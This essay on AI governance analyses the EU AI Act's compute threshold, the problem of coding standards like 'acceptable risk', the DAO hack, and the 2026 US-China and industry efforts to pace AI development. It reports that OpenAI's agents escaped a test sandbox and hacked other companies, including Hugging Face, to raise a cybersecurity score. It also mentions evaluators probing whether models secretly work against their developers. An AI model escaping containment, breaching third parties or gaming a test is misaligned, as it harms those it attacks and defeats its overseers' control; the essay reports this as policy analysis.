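One rule in the EU AI Act is much easier to automate. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of July 2026). The Act treats such a model as posing systemic risk and requires its developer to evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block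 market access*).

A developer can estimate the count from the number of weights in the model and the number of tokens in its training data. For each token, the model performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights, so

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens.

A model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

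6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations,

which is 3.6 times the limit.

The formula is an approximation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, compared it with a more detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 and the detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Both are well over the limit, but a model just under the limit by the formula, at 9.7 × 10^24, could be over it by the detailed calculation, at about 1.03 × 10^25.

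Another method of estimating training operations multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed they achieved. For 3,000 chips running for 90 days at a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, the total is 9.3 × 10^24 operations if they achieved 40% of that speed and 1.05 × 10^25 if they achieved 45%. Erben and colleagues prefer this method for regulation because it reveals less about the model's design. They would have developers report the results of both methods, so that regulators could investigate large differences, and would allow a margin of error.

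Someone also has to decide which operations count. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the total includes all computation before a model's release that is "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as generating artificial training data. Software can add up the operations in a failed experiment, but a person has to decide whether they fit that description.

### When the number stops tracking danger

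Two models with the same number of weights can have very different counts of training operations. Some models use only a small part of their weights for each token, and Erben and colleagues would count only those. If a model had 400 billion weights but used 17 billion for each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, well under the limit. Such a model might be less capable than one that used all its weights, but probably by less than one would expect from the difference in operations.

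The limit also becomes easier to avoid as training methods improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, matching the model that took 3.6 × 10^25 operations will take

3.6 × 10^25 / 3^*t*

operations after *t* years. This falls below 10^25 when *t* is about 1.17, or after 14 months. A developer could then build an equally capable model without triggering the presumption, even if everyone counted every operation correctly.

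Nobody knows the rate of improvement precisely. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Across that range, the same model would drop below the limit after 9 to 26 months. Erben and colleagues say measuring the rate by experiment is prohibitively expensive, so regulators can't easily narrow the range.

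Developers also increasingly improve models after the main training run, or let them compute for longer when answering a question. Erben and colleagues conclude that the link between compute and ability has weakened, though they still consider training compute the best measure available before a model's release. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that proving a model was trained with fewer than a certain number of operations doesn't show that the limit addresses the danger.

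### Who can move the line

The Act requires the Commission to change the figure when necessary to keep up with technology. The Commission can do so through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the legislature has given it. The European Parliament or the member governments can block the change by objecting, normally within three months.

More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the limit of 10^25 operations, because the same number of operations now produces a more capable model. The reasons to raise it are that regulators can assess only a limited number of models and that society may learn to cope with abilities that once seemed dangerous. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their projections of how many models would pass 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25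 to 2,007.

If the limit were 10^26, the model in the example would no longer be presumed to pose a systemic risk, though the model itself would be the same.

France and Germany also pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities and postponed work on the wider criteria for systemic risk. But in April it had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, and the July text kept the threshold at 10^25.

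A formula could update the limit without a new decision each time. Erben and colleagues describe one option, which sets the limit at a tenth of the largest known training run. If that run took 5 × 10^26 operations, the limit would be 5 × 10^25. The companies with the most chips would then raise the limit for all models, including those already on sale, by training larger ones.

The Act allows a model's classification to be corrected in either direction. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that developers can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit if it considers the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. These corrections make the rule more sensible, but they require judgement, which an automatic check would avoid.

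### Turning "acceptable" into code

Lawyers distinguish between rules, which settle in advance what is allowed, and standards, which leave more to the judgement of whoever applies them. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule, and a duty to drive safely is a standard. In the EU AI Act, passing the numerical limit triggers a standard. The developer must reduce systemic risk, but the Act doesn't specify in numbers how much may remain.

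Suppose a legislature required developers to keep the risk from their models "acceptable", and a programmer had to write software to check this. Even after someone had chosen the evaluations, the programmer would need a way to compare different kinds of harm. The following invented figures show how much the software's result depends on the method of comparison.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
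| Worst harm | Cyberattack costing €1 billion | Pandemic costing €10 trillion |
| Chance per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Average cost per year | €1 million | €10 million |
| Allowed if the chance of disaster must stay below 1 in 10,000 | No | Yes |
| Allowed if the average cost must stay below €5 million a year | Yes | No |

Both programs are reasonable readings of "acceptable", but they give opposite results for each model. The programmer would also have to decide whether a model's benefits could offset its risks, and what to do when nobody could estimate a one-in-a-million chance with any confidence. The legislature left these questions open, perhaps because its members couldn't agree on them.

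A regulator applying the standard by hand would face the same choices, but would usually have to give reasons that a company can challenge in court. A setting in a program may never receive public attention. If the program is published, though, anyone could read that the limit was €5 million and object to it, whereas an official might apply a similar limit without stating it.

Using a language model as the judge would lose that advantage. Nobody would have to write down a limit, but the verdict would depend on the model's training and the wording of the question. The model could generate reasons for its verdict, but they might not be what produced it.

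### The DAO

In 2016 investors tried putting an organisation's rules entirely into code. The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", was an investment fund with no employees. It ran on Ethereum, a shared ledger maintained by many computers running the same software. A program on the ledger held the fund's money and paid it out automatically. After its launch that April, The DAO raised about 11.5 million ether, Ethereum's currency, worth roughly $150 million, from more than 18,000 investors. The fund's terms gave its code priority over any description of what the code did.

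Investors could leave the fund and take their share, but the code sent the money before it reduced their balance. On 17 June 2016, an attacker exploited this with a program that requested another payment as soon as one arrived. Since the balance hadn't changed yet, the code paid again. An investor with a share of 100 ether who did this 30 times would receive 3,000. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund, then worth $50 million to $60 million. The code held the money in a separate fund for about four weeks, which gave everyone else time to debate a response.

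Every payment followed the code. Some participants therefore thought that the attacker had broken no rule, and someone claiming to be the attacker published a letter saying so. Others replied that investors had put their money into a shared fund and nobody had meant to let one of them empty it. Both sides agreed that the code had run correctly, so proving that it had couldn't resolve the dispute.

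Most of Ethereum's users sided with the investors. On 20 July 2016 they switched to new software that changed the ledger so that investors could reclaim their ether. A minority refused, arguing that people who could rewrite the ledger for a good reason could also rewrite it for a bad one. They kept the original version, now called Ethereum Classic, which was still running in November 2026.

The code contained no procedure for such a decision. The people running the computers made it by choosing which software to use, and some of them had money in the fund. An agreement on AI chips could at least name in advance who may sign a change to the rules. But the minority of Ethereum users who disagreed could leave and keep their own version of the network. A country would find that much harder if its chips enforced rules it no longer accepted.

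### Narrow rules and human appeal

The DAO is an extreme example because its code was new and complicated, controlled a large sum of money and acted without waiting for anyone's approval. Supporters of automated compliance can reply that clear, narrow rules with an appeal to a human avoid many of these problems. If software wrongly flags a model as having passed 10^25 operations, the developer can show its records to the Commission before anyone imposes a fine. O'Keefe and Frazier's proposals also allow for correction through a summary for human review and a presumption that evidence can overturn.

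This reply is good where the parties already accept a common authority. A company in France that disagrees with the Commission can go to the EU's courts, and it will usually obey the judgment even if it loses. It can let software handle routine cases because it trusts the courts to decide the others.

Rival states have far fewer ways to appeal a program's verdict. If a program reported that China had broken an agreement with the United States, neither government would be likely to accept an appeal in the other's courts. They could set up a joint panel, but they would have to agree on its members and on what happened if it split evenly. They could also treat the program's verdict as final, but both would then have to accept in advance whatever the code did, including anything its programmers had failed to foresee.

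## The 2026 attempts to slow AI development together

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development."

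Over the next few months, AI companies and the American and Chinese governments all discussed some form of restraint. Their attempts, and how far they got, are evidence about whether a lack of verification is what keeps them racing.

### A request for tools

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz reprints it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories say that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" such research, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

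*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list saved that day, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The number later passed 1,300. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. According to an early count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing.

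People with quite different views could sign the letter because they only had to support preparing for a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow down. A colleague who signed as "viemccoy" was not in favour of stopping. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to plan for one. The signatures show wide support for having the option to slow down, but are much weaker evidence of how many signatories would use it.

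The letter doesn't mention verification, though one signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, separately called for "credible, verifiable international coordination". Engineers at Amodo, who are building a pilot system to rerun AI work, understood the letter's request for tools as a request for verification tools. They argue that verification would let the United States and China pace AI development "without having to naively trust one another". A system might show, for example, that a group of chips was only answering questions, not training a model, or that a training run used the agreed code and data.

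Amodo also asks companies and governments which of these claims they most need to check, because some tools can check only one of them. Engineers can develop general components now, but they are also waiting for politicians to tell them what an agreement would limit.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Amodei proposed a method that relied on people instead of devices. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told the Indian Express that an independent evaluator would work inside each AI company with continuing access to training. Checkpoints would take effect when a model showed specified dangerous abilities. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and on 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

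Anthropic began in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly. Its other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need permission to publish.

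OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of the assessments, a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's internal systems and its handling of risks | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
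| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months, and OpenAI chooses which employees it may interview |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
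| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Mother Jones makes similar criticisms in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), though its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

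Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right on the published terms. For example, Apollo can't report what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can publish the refusal. Readers would know that something was missing but not whether it mattered. Inspectors would be in a similar position if a warhead's owner declined to release a test result.

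Evaluators also need tools, because even with full access they may be unable to read everything that thousands of AI agents have done. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR employees and another researcher investigate on site for a total of six days. The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

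The third initiative, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is a voluntary agreement from late September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. The accord's assurance is a promise to bring in human evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have at least started to keep that promise, but they choose their own evaluators, and a signatory could break its pledge without breaking any law.

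None of these arrangements slows AI development by itself, and so far they have mainly produced information. In November, METR published a report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research, and NPR says the report led to calls for new regulation. Evaluators could also help rival companies control their pace by confirming that each was keeping to a shared limit, but the companies would first have to agree on that limit.

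Evaluators in California would also tell Washington nothing about laboratories in China. Zhao says that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, and that a recent Chinese safety framework lists risks such as models deceiving their evaluators. But the framework is only guidance, and no Chinese rule entitles independent evaluators to remain inside a company while it trains a model.

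### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The US and Chinese governments agreed in May to hold new talks on AI safety. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

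The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the two sides still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said both sides would use the coming Shenzhen summit to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Rediff (2026) reports both this and the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi spoke more generally of working together to keep AI "under human control".

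TechRadar points out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor the military commitment. For now it rests entirely on promises. To monitor it, the governments would have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. An officer who approves a new target every 20 seconds is involved, but may be doing little more than pressing a button. A log of approvals could show that someone pressed the button, but not whether the officer had thought about the decision, and neither army is likely to give its rival such a log.

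Trump had already explained why he did not want to go further. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him saying in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

Chinese officials have mostly objected to the way Americans present the issue. When Reuters asked on 14 September about the calls to slow down and Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. In November Mao Ning, a ministry spokeswoman, said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. Zhao notes that the spokesman in September took no position on any particular way of pacing development. It is unclear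 from these statements whether Beijing would accept inspections or limits of its own.

### Missing tools or missing interest

According to the letter's signatories and the engineers, slowing AI development has to wait for verification tools. Companies and countries might be willing to slow down together, but each fears that the others would secretly continue. Vice President Vance's remark that the United States might not pause because China might not supports this view. If that fear is the main obstacle, better verification could make a large difference.

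The other explanation is that the leader doesn't want the bargain. In the earlier example of two AI developers, joint restraint was worth 3 to each. Suppose that one side now expects to win an open race and gain 5, unless the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves it with nothing. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at *d*, racing is worth

5 × (1 − *d*),

which is more than 3 whenever *d* is below 40%. Even a perfect detector makes no difference, because the 3 already assumes that nobody cheats.

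The leader's estimate of its lead also matters. If it thinks it has only a 70% chance of winning, and would get nothing if it lost, racing is worth 3.5 × (1 − *d*). It would then prefer restraint if *d* were above about 14%. A shrinking lead or a frightening accident could therefore make the leader want restraint, which better verification could not do.

Trump's remarks fit this second explanation better, although they are ambiguous. His refusal to "open it up" may be a refusal to reveal American technology, so a check that kept models and data secret might satisfy him. His refusal to put on the brakes is harder to overcome with a verification device, because the device would verify the very slowdown he rejects. Politicians also tend to sound tougher in public than in negotiations, so his remarks alone aren't conclusive.

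Agreements that need no new technology provide better evidence. Governments can warn each other about an accident by telephone, yet the incident channel was still not operating seven weeks after they announced it. Seven weeks is not very long, however, since the hotline between Washington and Moscow took about ten weeks to start working after the two governments signed the agreement in June 1963.

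A planned memorandum between the United States and China on preventing military crises is a little more telling. It isn't an AI agreement, but it has been delayed even though it requires no verification technology. China's Foreign Ministry said in September that the two countries had agreed to sign it, and Beijing is reportedly keen. The delay on the American side, at least, is political, because the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much the memorandum should cover, according to South China Morning Post reporting from November relayed by Kommersant.

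The companies face fewer technical obstacles than the states. Anthropic and OpenAI share a legal system, and METR now works inside both. If a lack of tools were the only problem, the two companies could already agree on a simple limit and ask METR to check it. But a company that wants a verified agreement might still have good reason not to make one. It would still be competing with companies that had not joined, and Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, points out that a coordinated slowdown raises antitrust problems.

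OpenAI paused training of its own models after the Hugging Face attack, which shows that a developer will sometimes stop without any assurance about its rivals. But OpenAI had an immediate reason, since its systems had just broken into other companies. A developer would give up more in a long slowdown to prevent a danger that has not yet appeared, and the benefit would be less obvious.

On the whole, the events of 2026 suggest that a lack of interest is the larger obstacle for the US government, while a lack of tools is a more serious obstacle for the companies. The two can reinforce each other. A president who doubts that anyone could verify a slowdown has little reason to consider whether he wants one, and engineers find it harder to build the tools while no government has said what it wants to verify.

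### If Beijing intends to cheat

Some American critics think verification would fail because China would enter an agreement in bad faith. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, claim that Beijing favours AI arms control partly because it "intends to cheat" while American companies obey the law. They add that China is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else. In their view, verification is almost impossible because the same model can write both a legal brief and a fraudulent email. They would deny China chips and other technology instead.

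They offer no direct evidence of what Beijing intends, and argue instead from China's conduct in trade agreements and from German and Soviet violations of arms treaties. The German case illustrates a different problem from the one they intend. By their own account, other countries knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to respond, so better verification would not have helped.

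Their technical objection is strong against rules about how people use a model, but weaker against rules about chips or training runs, which inspectors can count. It is also in tension with their own policy, because they say that computing time cannot be inspected or limited, yet they want strict controls on Chinese access to chips, including chips already in use and chips rented through the cloud. Enforcing these controls would require finding out where chips are and who is using them, which is much of what a verification system would have to do.

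Amodo replies that distrust is the reason to build verification, since parties that trusted each other would need less of it. This is a good answer to the objection about cheating if the checks can withstand a state that is trying to defeat them, but nobody has yet shown that they can. It doesn't address the critics' other objection, that even if China complied, it might gain more from an agreement than the United States would.

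How much China gained would depend on the type of limit. If China is one year behind, a cap at the level of today's best American models could let it catch up in a year while the United States stood still. If both countries instead halved their rate of progress, the technical gap would stay the same and China would need two years to cover it. Washington would probably prefer the slowdown and Beijing the cap. The cap is also easier to check, since inspectors can look for training runs above a fixed size but have no agreed way to measure a country's rate of progress.

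Amodei's proposal shows why Beijing might be wary. Zhao says it combines pacing with measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China, and that Beijing is likely to judge it on both. Even the talks can look like a way to gain an advantage. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials recommended them to Washington partly for insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That would give Chinese officials some reason to say as little as possible.

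### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Governments could test whether verification is what keeps them from an agreement by having officials say in advance what verification they would accept and what limit they would accept with it. A government that lacks only the means of verification should be able to describe an agreement it would sign if the checks worked. If it rejected that agreement after independent teams had shown that the checks worked, its objection was probably not about verification.

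Funding verification research, as the letter asks, would be a weaker sign that a government wants an agreement. Even the highest estimate for developing FlexHEG, $100 million, is a small sum for either government. The research would keep the option of an agreement open, but a government could also fund it to postpone a decision.

American officials' beliefs about the size of their lead could provide better evidence. If they came to believe that China was only a month or two behind, and then grew more willing to negotiate although the verification tools had not improved, this would support the view that interest had been missing. If they grew more willing after a successful verification trial while still believing they had a long lead, this would support the letter's explanation. Another serious accident would make the comparison harder, because it could make both governments more interested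 in restraint and more willing to pay for the tools.

The simplest agreements will provide the earliest evidence. In early December, Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). If the incident channel and the military memorandum are working by the spring, November's delays will look like ordinary bureaucracy. If officials are still arguing about them, a lack of better sensors is probably not what is holding up an agreement on AI.
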